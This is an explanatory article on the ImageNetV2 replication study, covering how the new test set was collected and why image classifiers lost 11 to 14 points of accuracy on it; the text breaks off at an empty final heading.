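# ImageNetV2: why image classifiers lose accuracy on a freshly collected test set

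## What the ImageNet test set measures and why its reuse raised doubts

ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar of the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2019. They had repeated, as closely as they could, the process used to create the standard test images of ImageNet, the benchmark that computer vision researchers had used to measure progress for most of a decade. They wanted to know whether classifiers that did well on the old images would do equally well on new ones of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that every model they tested lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. How to interpret that loss depends on what an ImageNet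 score measures and on how researchers had been using the old test images before 2019.

### Classifiers and the data they need

An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and returns the class with the highest score. Nearly all the classifiers in the 2019 experiment are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure runs many times through a large set of labelled images, the training set, and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the correct classes score higher.

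A network that does well on its training images may have memorised them. As a sanity check, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained networks directly on the test data, and every design they tried reached 100% on both of their image benchmarks. Such a score doesn't show how well a network would classify new images. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled images during training and use them to test the finished classifier. These images are the test set, and the share it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

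Training has settings, called hyperparameters, that the procedure does not adjust automatically, such as how much each step changes the parameters and how long training lasts. People usually choose them by trying several combinations and comparing the results. The textbook approach is to compare them on a third set of images, the validation set, so that the test set stays untouched until the end.

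### Where the ImageNet images came from

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009 to try to collect pictures for most English nouns. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". By August 2014 the full collection held about 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. Most people use "ImageNet" to mean a much smaller selection, prepared for a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this selection in detail. Its list of 1,000 classes has stayed the same since 2012. The list includes 120 breeds of dog, and no class on it is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy.

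| Part of the 2012 data | Images | Images per class | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation set | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test set | 100,000 | 100 | withheld |

The organisers collected candidate images for each class by typing its synonyms into several image search engines. They expanded the queries where they could ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into languages such as Chinese and Italian. Because search results are messy, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to clean them. The workers saw the candidate images with the definition of the class and marked those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and it stayed only if a convincing majority had marked it.

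The workers judged whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a whippet, which is easier than deciding which of 1,000 classes it shows. The picture could also contain other objects that the workers weren't asked about, but each image still got exactly one label. Later studies found many images whose label was wrong or incomplete.

The single label also shaped the scoring. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A classifier cannot tell which of the two is the official label, so the organisers let each program return five classes per image and counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images answered correctly under this rule. Top-1 accuracy counts only the images whose official label is the classifier's highest-scoring class. The best model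 in the 2019 experiment had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96% on the old images. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition and set off the boom in neural networks, had a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. The losses of 11 to 14 points are in top-1 accuracy.

### How the validation set became the test set

The organisers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images to stop people from fitting their models to them. To get a score, a team had to send its predictions to an evaluation server, which accepted a limited number of requests. The 50,000 validation images came with labels, so anyone could download them and score a model as often as they liked, and most papers ended up reporting accuracy on them. Recht and colleagues therefore use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet, and they chose to replicate the validation set. From here on, "the original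 test set" means the 50,000 validation images.

This largely removed the separation between choosing a model and grading it. Fregonara and colleagues give examples from published code. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, measures accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the network with the best score. The published code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three influential image models of the early 2020s, even prints the validation score under the name "test". These practices are open and common. By 2019 researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Each paper also rests on many runs that it doesn't report.

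*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that machine learning practitioners put test sets on the internet for everyone, even though statistical theory prescribed keeping them locked away.

### Why reuse could inflate the scores

The vault is needed because the accuracy researchers measure differs from the accuracy they care about. They care about accuracy on an endless supply of labelled photographs produced by the same process as the test images. Statisticians call such a supply a distribution, and Recht and colleagues write it as D. A classifier's population error, L_D, is the probability that it mislabels a photograph drawn at random from D, and its population accuracy is one minus that. Nobody can measure L_D directly, so researchers estimate it with L_S, the share of images in a finite test set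 S that the classifier gets wrong.

The test set gives a very good estimate of a classifier's accuracy, but only if the test images had no influence on the classifier. The best model in the 2019 experiment scored 82.9% on the original test set, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.5% to 83.2%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that once a modeller has chosen a second model based on the first model's test score, the data can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense. It recommends keeping several test sets and using each one only for validation after a round of use.

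Choosing a model by its test score can inflate the accuracy a team reports. Suppose a team trains 100 variants of a classifier, each with a population accuracy of exactly 75%. On 50,000 test images, their measured accuracies will scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, because each variant gets somewhat different images right by chance. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about two and a half standard deviations above the average, so a team that keeps it will report roughly 75.5%. On fresh images, the same variant would score about 75%. With a test set of only 1,000 images, the team would report about 78.4%.

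Half a point is not much, and nobody in the example has cheated. But the team will probably build its next 100 variants on the winner and keep the luckiest of those, and other teams will read the paper and start from there. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how scores on the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition can keep improving while true performance does not. This is called adaptive overfitting. It is "adaptive" because earlier scores guide later choices, and this feedback contributes more to the overfitting than the number of evaluations alone.

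The example somewhat overstates the inflation. Real variants make many of the same mistakes, which narrows the spread of their scores, and they differ in true quality, so the highest score often belongs to a model that really is better. Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation on several small benchmarks and found that it was real but mostly small. In 2019 nobody had such measurements for ImageNet, although researchers had been choosing models by their scores on its test set for years.

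### The other suspect: a change in the images

Scores can also fall because of distribution shift, which is unrelated to reuse. Distribution shift means that two datasets come from different processes, so they contain different kinds of images under the same class names. The difference can be small, such as a few more cluttered scenes or a different camera angle on teapots.

ImageNet itself has a shift of this sort between its training and validation images. The training images came from several search engines, among them Google, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, add that the organisers gathered the evaluation images up to three years after the training images. They also examined some of the classes and found that the training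 images for "canoe" are mainly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, while the validation images are all kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires.

The planetarium class shows how accuracy could fall in a replication without any overfitting. One building appears in the validation images and many times in the training set, so a classifier can learn to recognise it and score well on the class. If someone collected 50 new photographs of planetariums from around the world, the classifier's accuracy on the class would probably fall, and it would fall just as far for a classifier never tuned on the validation images.

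For ImageNetV2, the shift is between the original test images and the new ones. Recht and colleagues tried hard to keep it small, but they also point out that neither distribution has a precise definition. The original distribution, D, resulted from a particular set of searches and a particular group of workers in a particular period, and nobody can write it as a formula.

### Splitting the drop into three parts

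Let S′ be the new test set and D′ the distribution it came from. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a classifier's error on the old test set and its error on the new one as follows:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

This equation holds for any four numbers, because L_D and L_D′ cancel. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the second is the distribution gap and the third is the generalization gap. L is an error, so a bracket is negative when it contributes to a loss of accuracy. If the equation is written with accuracies instead, the signs flip.

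Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores 76% on the original test set and 64% on the new one, a drop of 12 points. Suppose also that its population accuracy is 74% on the old distribution and 65% on the new. Then the adaptivity gap accounts for 2 points (76 to 74), the distribution gap for 9 (74 to 65) and the generalization gap for 1 (65 to 64). In practice, only the two test scores are known, and the population accuracies have to be inferred.

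The generalization gap, which is the random error from sampling the new images, is too small to explain an 11-point drop. Nobody had tuned a classifier on the new images, so standard confidence intervals apply. For 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval of at most two.

The other two terms, the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, can't be separated using one model's pair of scores. On a fresh sample from exactly the old distribution, scores would fall if the adaptivity gap caused the drop and stay the same if the distribution gap did. The clean experiment is therefore to collect one large set of images, split it at random, and hide half of it for several years. The 100,000 images with withheld labels come fairly close, since Russakovsky and colleagues describe randomly dividing the newly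 collected images into validation and test sets. But competitors had also been submitting predictions on them, though in limited numbers, and Recht and colleagues write that they know of no suitable hidden set for ImageNet.

To distinguish adaptive overfitting from a distribution gap, "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested many classifiers from different years. Later models come out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they have presumably overfitted more. If adaptive overfitting caused the accuracy drop, newer models should lose more accuracy on the new images than older ones. In the extreme case, population accuracy would have stopped rising at some point while published scores kept rising. A distribution gap implies no such pattern, because harder images are harder for old and new models alike.

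If the adaptivity gap made up most of the 11 to 14 point drop, then part of the progress on ImageNet was progress only on 50,000 particular photographs. If the distribution gap did, the progress was real, but the accuracy figures depended on details of how people had picked the images, details that four careful researchers working from the published documentation had failed to reproduce.

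## How the new test set was collected

Recht and colleagues also had practical reasons for modeling the new test set on the validation images rather than another part of ImageNet. Flickr lets programs search its photographs by keyword and date, so the team could return to a single source. The validation labels are public, so they could also check what each class contained, which its name doesn't always reveal. The "canoe" class, for example, includes kayaks.

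The team aimed for 10,000 images, ten per class, as a compromise. A larger set would have narrowed the confidence interval, which was about one percentage point either way. But Flickr has a limited number of good photographs of a given object from a given period, so a larger set would have meant searching a longer period, and some classes change with time. Cars and mobile phones, for example, had changed a good deal since the late 2000s. The team also worried that ImageNet's collection might already have used up the easy photographs and left the hard ones, and a small set reduced that risk.

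### Searching Flickr

For each class, the team queried Flickr once per WordNet synonym. They requested up to 100 images per class, split across the synonyms, so a class with four synonyms got up to 25 images per synonym. They chose 100 because they needed ten images per class and expected about a tenth of the results to be good enough, similar to the yield in the original project.

Searching by synonym brings in some wrong pictures. Kisel and colleagues cite the class "diaper, nappy, napkin", whose third word isn't really a synonym of the other two. A search for "napkin" will mostly return table napkins. A replication still has to run such searches, because the ImageNet team ran them and some of the results may have ended up among the original images.

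The query also determines in advance which label an image can get. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls this the "proposed label". The new test set was collected with the same procedure, including this step.

The team searched for photographs from the year right after ImageNet's collection ended. Searching the same years as ImageNet would have avoided any change over time, but ImageNet might have used up the best photographs from those years, and the team couldn't easily tell how far the supply had run down. The search might also have turned up pictures closely related to existing ImageNet ones, which are hard to detect. The organisers released the final 2012 data on 10 July 2012, and the first searches covered photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013. The team expected the change over time to be small because one year is much shorter than ImageNet's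 own collection period.

The team sorted Flickr search results by upload date. Sorting by "relevance" or "interestingness" would probably have produced cleaner pictures, but Flickr may compute those rankings with machine learning models trained on ImageNet. If so, a search for "whippet" would mainly return whippets that existing classifiers already recognise, and a test set built from them would overstate those classifiers' accuracy.

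Another group made similar choices when collecting a training set from Flickr tags, without any human labelling, for *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019). They avoided Google because its image search relies on models trained on human-labelled examples, and they used photographs from July 2014 to July 2019 to rule out any overlap with ImageNet's validation images. That window is safer against duplicates than ImageNetV2's, but it is five times as long and starts two years later, which matters more for a test set meant to match the original.

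The first searches didn't produce enough good images for every class. The team widened them in five steps, and moved a class to the next step only if it still needed more images:

1. Add a word from the parent class to the query, if that word also appears in the definition of the class.
2. Raise the limit from 100 to 200 images.
3. Extend the period by a year, to 11 July 2014.
4. Join compound words, so that "dial phone" becomes "dialphone".
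5. Pick other query words by hand, including translations.

The ImageNet team had also added parent words and translated queries. The Berkeley team devised the other steps, and the last one leaves the most room for personal judgement. The Berkeley team collected 208,145 candidate images in total. The first round could have supplied at most 100,000 of them, so more than half came from the wider searches.

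### Asking people which images fit

Many of the candidate images were blurry, broke the rules (no paintings, for example) or had nothing to do with the class. Like the ImageNet team, Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort them. A worker saw a grid of 48 images and had to tick those that contained, for example, at least one English foxhound. The page included the dictionary definition of the class and a link to its Wikipedia article. Workers were supposed to tick an image even if other objects partly hid the dog or the scene was cluttered, but to leave out drawings and paintings.

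The instructions closely follow the original ones but aren't worded identically. The page layout also differs a little. The new grid takes up more than one screen, so workers had to scroll, but they saw the images in more detail than the original workers did.

The team also mixed old images into the new ones without telling the workers. Each grid contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the class in question and three from a class close to it in the WordNet hierarchy. To make the old images hard to spot, the team resized the new images to the most common size of the old ones and disguised the web addresses. At least ten workers judged each grid, and the team used enough grids to get votes on at least 20 of the 50 original images in every class.

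An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it when the grid was about its class, so an image ticked by eight of ten workers has a frequency of 0.8. The ImageNet organisers had filtered images by the same kind of vote, but they called it majority voting. The term "selection frequency" comes from the Berkeley team, according to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020).

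Selection frequency depends on whether workers understand the class as well as on the quality of the photograph, so a clear photograph can score low. The old images of the class "African elephant" mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, since nearly everyone knows what an elephant looks like. The old images of "nail" scored much lower because many workers confused the class, which means the metal fastener, with fingernails.

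It also depends on how carefully the workers vote. Engstrom and colleagues later repeated the annotation with the same software and listed several loose ends in the original run:

- It paid 10 cents per grid and accepted any worker, where a common safeguard is to admit only people with a good record on earlier tasks.
- It showed the images of a grid in the same order to every worker, so an image's position could have influenced its votes.
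- In 5.6% of the annotations, the same worker had judged the same image more than once.

These problems don't obviously favour either set of images, because old and new images appeared in the same grids and the workers couldn't tell them apart. But they make the absolute numbers hard to interpret. An average selection frequency of 0.71 for the old images doesn't mean that 29% of them are bad, and a different or better-paid crowd might have produced another figure.

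### Removing near-duplicates

Because the photographs were sorted by upload date, a big event during the search period brought in many pictures of the same scene. The class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, filled up with similar pictures because of the London Olympics in the summer of 2012. The original validation set has very few such series, and its creators had removed near-duplicates, so Recht and colleagues did too.

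The ImageNetV2 team was even more concerned about candidates that closely resembled existing ImageNet images. A network could classify a near-copy of a training image correctly because it had memorized the original, and researchers may already have tuned their models to a near-copy of an old validation image.

To find near-duplicates, the team compared images in three ways. The simplest was to subtract the raw pixel values, which finds exact copies but can miss cropped or shifted ones. They also compared the numbers each image produced in one of the last layers of VGG, an image classifier trained by other researchers. These numbers summarise what a picture shows. The third measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

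To find duplicates, the researchers looked up the 30 images nearest to each candidate by each measure. With the first two measures, they searched all the other candidates and all of the original ImageNet data. Structural similarity takes much longer to compute, so they limited that search to the candidates and the five ImageNet classes closest to the candidate's own. They then inspected the pairs below a set distance by eye to decide which were duplicates.

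As far as Recht and colleagues could find out, the ImageNet team had compared only pixels. The new study's stricter search is therefore a small departure from the original procedure, and Recht and colleagues say it may have changed the distribution slightly. They accepted this because a hidden duplicate would have undermined the experiment. They also looked through the old validation set and found very few near-duplicates, which suggests that the weaker method had worked reasonably well there.

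### The rule nobody could copy

The team now had a pool of candidate images with votes and needed a rule for choosing ten per class. They could not exactly reproduce the obvious choice, the ImageNet team's majority rule, because the number of votes it required varied by class and the ImageNet publications don't report these thresholds.

In principle, one could recompute the thresholds. Jia Deng, who led the original ImageNet paper, describes the algorithm in a 2012 doctoral thesis. The description is clear but leaves out details such as how to group the votes into bins and how many images to use, and Recht and colleagues chose not to guess them.

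Even an exact list of thresholds might not have helped. The ImageNet project employed more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and a threshold fitted to their votes may be too strict or too lenient for other people. The 2018 experiment could not use the Mechanical Turk workforce of 2010 to 2012. If the new workers were more hesitant than the old ones, for example, the old thresholds would have rejected images that the old workers would have accepted.

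The team put old images into the grids to see how the workers of 2018 judged images that had passed the original filter. They could then look for new images that the same workers judged in the same way, without needing to know how that filter worked.

### Three ways to draw ten images

Recht and colleagues drew three versions of the test set from the same candidate pool. For the main one, MatchedFrequency, they matched the selection frequencies of the new images to those of the old images separately for each class, because classes like "African elephant" and "nail" differ too much for one overall average to be a good guide. They also matched the spread of selection frequencies within each class, using five bins.

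Engstrom and colleagues explain the method with the class "goldfish". If 40% of the old goldfish images have a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten goldfish images in MatchedFrequency come from candidates in that same bin. The table below fills in the other bins with invented numbers, assuming that workers cast exactly ten votes on each of 20 old images.

| Selection frequency | Votes out of 10 | Old images in the bin | Share of old images | New images to draw |
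| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 to under 0.2 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 6 or 7 | 8 | 40% | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 8, 9 or 10 | 6 | 30% | 3 |

The team picked candidates at random within each bin. If a bin ran out, they took images from the next higher bin that still had candidates. In the goldfish example, if only three candidates had six or seven votes, the fourth image would come from those with eight or more. This happened for 0.8% of the images in the new test set and made the set slightly easier, since workers agreed more often on the replacements.

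This method deliberately includes photographs that most workers didn't select, in the same proportion as the original test set. In the example, one of the ten new goldfish images had only two or three votes. The method is also fairly coarse. With 20 old images in a class, moving one to another bin changes that bin's share by five percentage points, or half an image in the new set. Each selection frequency is also based on about ten votes, and the resulting noise turned out to bias the matching.

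The other two versions have simpler rules. For Threshold0.7, the team drew ten images per class from the candidates with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten candidates from each class with the highest selection frequencies.

| Test set | How the images got in | Average selection frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original validation set | agreement thresholds, never published | 0.71 |
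| MatchedFrequency | same spread over five bins as the original, class by class | 0.73 |
| Threshold0.7 | drawn from candidates at 0.7 or above | 0.85 |
| TopImages | ten highest per class | 0.93 |

Threshold0.7 is arguably closest to the ImageNet team's method, since it also keeps images above a cut-off. But it applies the same cut-off to every class, which favours well-known objects. A cut-off of 0.7 is demanding for a class like "nail" but excludes almost nothing from "African elephant". MatchedFrequency is closest to the original in its average selection frequency, at 0.73 against 0.71, so the ImageNetV2 team reported their main results on it.

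All three versions have a higher average than the original test set, so by these votes alone, none of them should be harder. They also come from the same pool and went through the same kind of review for wrong labels, but the classifiers' average accuracy varies by about 14 percentage points across the three versions.

### Reviewing the images by hand

After sampling, the four researchers looked at every image themselves. They used a page that showed 20 images of one class at a time. The ten new images were at the top, ordered by the date they were taken, which made near-duplicates easy to see. Ten original validation images of the same class, chosen at random, were below them. A reviewer could tick any new image to remove it.

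The researchers removed images that represented the class poorly, looked very different from the class's original validation images, or were cartoons, paintings, drawings or computer renderings. They also removed images that were blurry or heavily edited, or that showed the object too small or mostly hidden. After each round of removals, they drew replacements from the candidate pool, and sometimes had to go back to Flickr for more. MatchedFrequency took 33 rounds, most of which changed only a few images.

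The team compared the new images with the original ones to find differences in what they showed. In one round, about half of the new images for the class "great white shark" showed models in museums or statues outdoors, while fewer of the original images did. Workers who selected these images had not clearly made a mistake, because the instructions excluded drawings and paintings but did not mention sculptures. The team replaced some of the artificial sharks with newly sampled images.

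Changing a dataset repeatedly until it looks right may bias the result, and whether a shark class has too many statues is a matter of taste. Recht and colleagues concede that some of their choices were subjective, but they doubt that a hands-off approach would have been more informative. If accuracy had dropped simply because the new set contained more black-and-white photographs than the old one, the experiment would have measured only the effect of that difference. They wanted to remove the obvious differences and find out whether accuracy still dropped.

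The team also accepted that reviewing might shift the distribution, because they cared more about correct labels than about matching the original distribution perfectly. Removing wrongly labelled images should make a test set easier, so it is unlikely to lower accuracy. Removing images because they looked unlike the old ones could in principle make the test set easier or harder. The team checked this afterwards and found that the review had raised accuracy.

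The review missed some errors. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) describes a later check of MatchedFrequency, using software that looks for images where several trained classifiers jointly disagree with the label. The check proposed relabelling 292 images (2.9%) and removing another 524 (5.2%). If all of these proposals are right, about 8% of the images still had a problem after 33 rounds, but that is probably an overestimate. The best classifiers in the check got at most 80.5% of this test set right, so their disagreement with a label is weaker evidence here than on the old images. The check used its strictest settings for that reason. Some errors were to be expected, because the new test set copied the original labelling process, including the mistakes it tends to make.

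The team's strongest safeguard against steering the test set was to wait until it was final before measuring any classifier's accuracy on the new images. If they had seen the scores earlier, they might have looked harder for faults in the images that models got wrong. The test set would then have depended on the existing models, which they wanted to avoid. They did use VGG earlier to find possible near-duplicates, but only to identify similar pairs, and a person made each decision. The team also saved the list of images after every round and, once the set was final, measured accuracy on the earlier versions as well.

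## How far accuracy fell in 2019

Once the list of images was final, Recht and colleagues ran 67 classifiers on both the original test set and the new one, without adjusting any of them to the new images. They downloaded trained networks that other researchers had released where they could, and otherwise ran the training commands that came with the published code. The scores therefore describe the classifiers people were using at the time, including any tuning on the original test set.

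### The 67 classifiers

Sixty-four of the models are convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image classification in the 2010s. These networks slide small filters across a picture, so they can detect a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, wherever it appears. The oldest is AlexNet, from 2012. PNASNet, from 2018, has the highest accuracy on the original test set, and its layout was found by an automated search. Families such as VGG and ResNet fall in between, and the number in each model's name is its number of layers (ResNet-50 has 50).

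Many of the 67 models are closely related, so their scores are not independent tests. Thirteen are ResNets, ten are VGGs, and several designs appear more than once because different groups released their own versions. Three versions of the Inception-v3 network scored 78.0%, 77.3% and 77.2% on the original test set and lost 11.9, 11.6 and 11.8 points on the new one. Their close agreement is reassuring, but three versions of one network add little to the evidence that classifiers in general lose accuracy.

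The other three models use Fisher vectors, the leading approach before neural networks. They describe small patches of each picture with hand-designed measurements, such as edge directions and local colours, compare the patches with a fixed set of typical ones, and pass a summary of the differences to a simple classifier. The Berkeley team wrote their own version because they found no public code that reached the published accuracy. Its top-5 accuracy was about 17 points below that reported in the 2012 competition, so it only roughly represents the best methods of that time. The team included these models to see whether a very different kind of classifier would follow the same trend.

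### The size of the drop

All 67 models scored lower on the new images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for six of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The drop is in percentage points.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Rank, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 (82.5 to 83.2) | 72.2 (71.3 to 73.1) | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 (77.9 to 78.7) | 67.0 (66.1 to 67.9) | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
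| ResNet-50 | 76.1 (75.8 to 76.5) | 63.3 (62.4 to 64.3) | 12.8 | 37, 39 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 (73.8 to 74.6) | 61.9 (60.9 to 62.8) | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 (56.1 to 57.0) | 44.0 (43.0 to 45.0) | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors (largest version) | 35.1 (34.7 to 35.5) | 24.1 (23.2 to 24.9) | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

Batch normalization, which one of the VGG networks uses, is a technique that rescales the values passing between layers to make training easier.

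Among the neural networks, the drop ranged from 10.3 points for a large NASNet, a close relative of PNASNet, to 13.6 points for MobileNet, a small network meant for phones. Summaries usually round this range to 11 to 14 points. Only ten of the 64 networks lost less than 11 points, and all ten were among the eleven most accurate on the original test set.

These losses are large compared with the differences between models. Apart from AlexNet and two networks built to match it, all the neural networks scored between 69.0% and 82.9% on the original images, so a 12-point loss is nearly as large as that whole range. PNASNet scored 72.2% on the new images, about the same as plain VGG-19, a 2014 design, scored on the original ones (72.4%).

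In tests by Recht and colleagues, the best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones. The best entries in the ImageNet competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. A leading network of 2018 therefore did about as well on the new images as the best entry of 2013 had done on the original ones, which the team described as a loss of about five years of progress.

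This comparison conveys the size of the drop, but it doesn't mean that five years of work were wasted, because the 2013 entry would presumably have lost accuracy on the new images too. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.4%, and PNASNet's lead over it grew from 17 points on the original test set to almost 23 on the new one. PNASNet's top-1 lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model scores 88.4% on the original images and 81.4% on ImageNetV2.

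### The weakest models

The three Fisher vector models had the lowest accuracy on the original test set, at 21.2%, 28.3% and 35.1%, and lost 6.2, 9.1 and 11.0 points on the new one. These drops don't show that the old methods were more robust than the neural networks, because a model that gets only 21% of the images right has little accuracy to lose. The weakest Fisher vector model lost 29% of its original accuracy, whereas AlexNet lost 22% and PNASNet 13%. In top-5 accuracy, where their original accuracy was higher, the two larger Fisher vector models fell by 12.4 and 13.2 points, more than any neural network.

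Which neural network held up better also depends on whether one counts the accuracy points lost or compares error rates. PNASNet lost fewer points than AlexNet, but its error rate rose by more than 60%, from 17.1% to 27.8%, while AlexNet's rose by less than 30%, from 43.5% to 56.0%. Recht and colleagues count points when they write that models became more robust as their accuracy improved.

### A nearly straight line

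If one plots each network as a dot, with its accuracy on the original images on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the new ones on the vertical axis, the dots lie close to a straight line. The team's fitted line, with accuracies in percent, is

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

For ResNet-50, the line predicts 1.11 × 76.1 − 20.2 = 64.3%. The measured accuracy was 63.3% (confidence interval 62.4% to 64.3%), so the prediction is at the upper edge of the interval. ResNet-50 is one of the poorer fits. The line is within half a point of the measured accuracy for the other three ResNet, VGG and PNASNet models in the table, and within about 1.5 points for all 64 neural networks. The largest error is for AlexNet, which scored 44.0% against a prediction of 42.5%.

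The slope of 1.11 means that if one network beats another by 10 points on the old images, it will typically beat it by about 11 on the new ones. To estimate the line's uncertainty, the team refitted it to 100,000 random resamples of the data, which gave 95% intervals of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope and −26.0 to −17.8 for the offset. A steeper line needs a lower offset to pass through the same dots, so the line's predictions vary much less than the offset does. For ResNet-50, the steepest slope and lowest offset predict 64.6% accuracy on the new images, and the flattest slope and highest offset predict 63.6%.

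More importantly, the whole interval for the slope is above 1. Growing overfitting among the later networks would have pushed the slope below 1.

The line fits well only within the accuracy range of the neural networks. It predicts about 3% for the weakest Fisher vector model, which scored 15%. Even among the networks, it is slightly too low for the best ones and for AlexNet, and slightly too high for most of those in between. Recht and colleagues found that the probit scale, which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, gives a better fit and brings the Fisher vector models onto the same line.

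### How little the ranks moved

Because the slope is positive and the dots lie close to the line, the order of the models hardly changed. Of the 67 models, 32 have the same rank on both test sets, and 59 moved by at most two places. The largest move was five places, by BN-Inception, which rose from 48th to 43rd. It scored 73.5% on the original images, in a part of the ranking where nine networks are within 1.1 points of each other, so a small difference was enough to move it past several others.

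Some of this stability is expected, because the 67 models span about 62 points on the original test set, and a drop of roughly 12 points for every model would not put AlexNet ahead of ResNet-152. The middle of the ranking is a harder test. The 26 networks in places 12 to 37 all scored between 76.1% and 79.7% on the original images, yet none of them moved by more than three places. If the networks' mistakes on the new images had been independent, random error of half a point or so per score would probably have shuffled them more. They presumably fail on many of the same images, so an unlucky draw lowers all their scores by about the same amount.

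The order of the top models means little. The four most accurate models on the original test set were two versions each of PNASNet and NASNet, which scored between 82.5% and 82.9%. On the new images, all four scored 72.1% or 72.2%, and the fourth-place model moved up to first. Beating the record by 0.2 points on either test set would therefore not show that a model was better.

The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes from results like this that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than scores. That seems right for someone choosing between network designs, but it is less help to someone who needs to know how often a classifier will be wrong. ResNet-50 had a published error rate of about one image in four, but it got more than one in three wrong on the new test set.

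### Sampling error

Sampling error is at most about one point either way, far too small to explain these drops. The standard error of ResNet-50's new score is about half a point, and the model's drop is about 25 times the combined standard error of its old and new scores.

The size of the drop is evidence against chance for each model separately. That all 67 models lost accuracy does not make chance even less likely, because they were all tested on the same images and a hard batch would have lowered every model's accuracy.

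This calculation covers only random variation. If the searches or the annotators systematically favoured harder pictures, collecting ten times as many images in the same way would have given a narrower interval around the same low score. Recht and colleagues count this effect as part of the distribution gap.

### Testing on held-out training images

The team also asked whether anyone could have predicted the drop from existing data. The original test images may have been unusual, either because researchers had tuned their networks to them for years or because the images were easier than the rest of ImageNet. If so, a network should score lower on other ImageNet images that it had not trained on.

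To check this, they used cross-validation. They drew 250,000 images from the ImageNet training set, with equal numbers from each class, and split them at random into five parts of 50,000, the size of the original test set. For each part, they trained a new ResNet-50 on the rest of the ImageNet training set plus the 50,000 original test images, which kept the amount of training data the same. They then tested the network on the part they had held out.

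| Images used for testing ResNet-50 | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original test set | 92.5 |
| Five held-out parts of the training set | 92.55 to 92.62 |
| ImageNetV2 | 84.7 |

The five held-out scores differ from each other and from the original score by about a tenth of a point, which is within the confidence intervals of roughly 0.2 points either way. (The team used a faster training recipe to save computing time. It cost about 0.4 points of top-5 accuracy on the original test set compared with the released ResNet-50, which is small next to the 8-point drop.)

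So ordinary cross-validation would not have predicted the drop. The result is also evidence against strong overfitting to the original test images, since a network did no better on them than on images that had never been used as a public benchmark. But the experiment used a single network design, and the team points out that the training images weren't completely untouched either, because researchers chose their training settings partly for fast training and high accuracy on those images. The original test images could also be slightly harder than the training images, which would hide a small amount of overfitting.

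The known difference in sources between the training images and the original test images had no measurable effect on ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy. ImageNetV2 differs from the original test set in some unexplained way that lowered this accuracy by 8 points.

Cross-validation can't detect that kind of difference. It splits images that the ImageNet team had already collected and filtered, so every part reflects the same choices of searches, workers and vote thresholds. Anyone collecting a new test set has to make those choices again.

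### Checking the manual review

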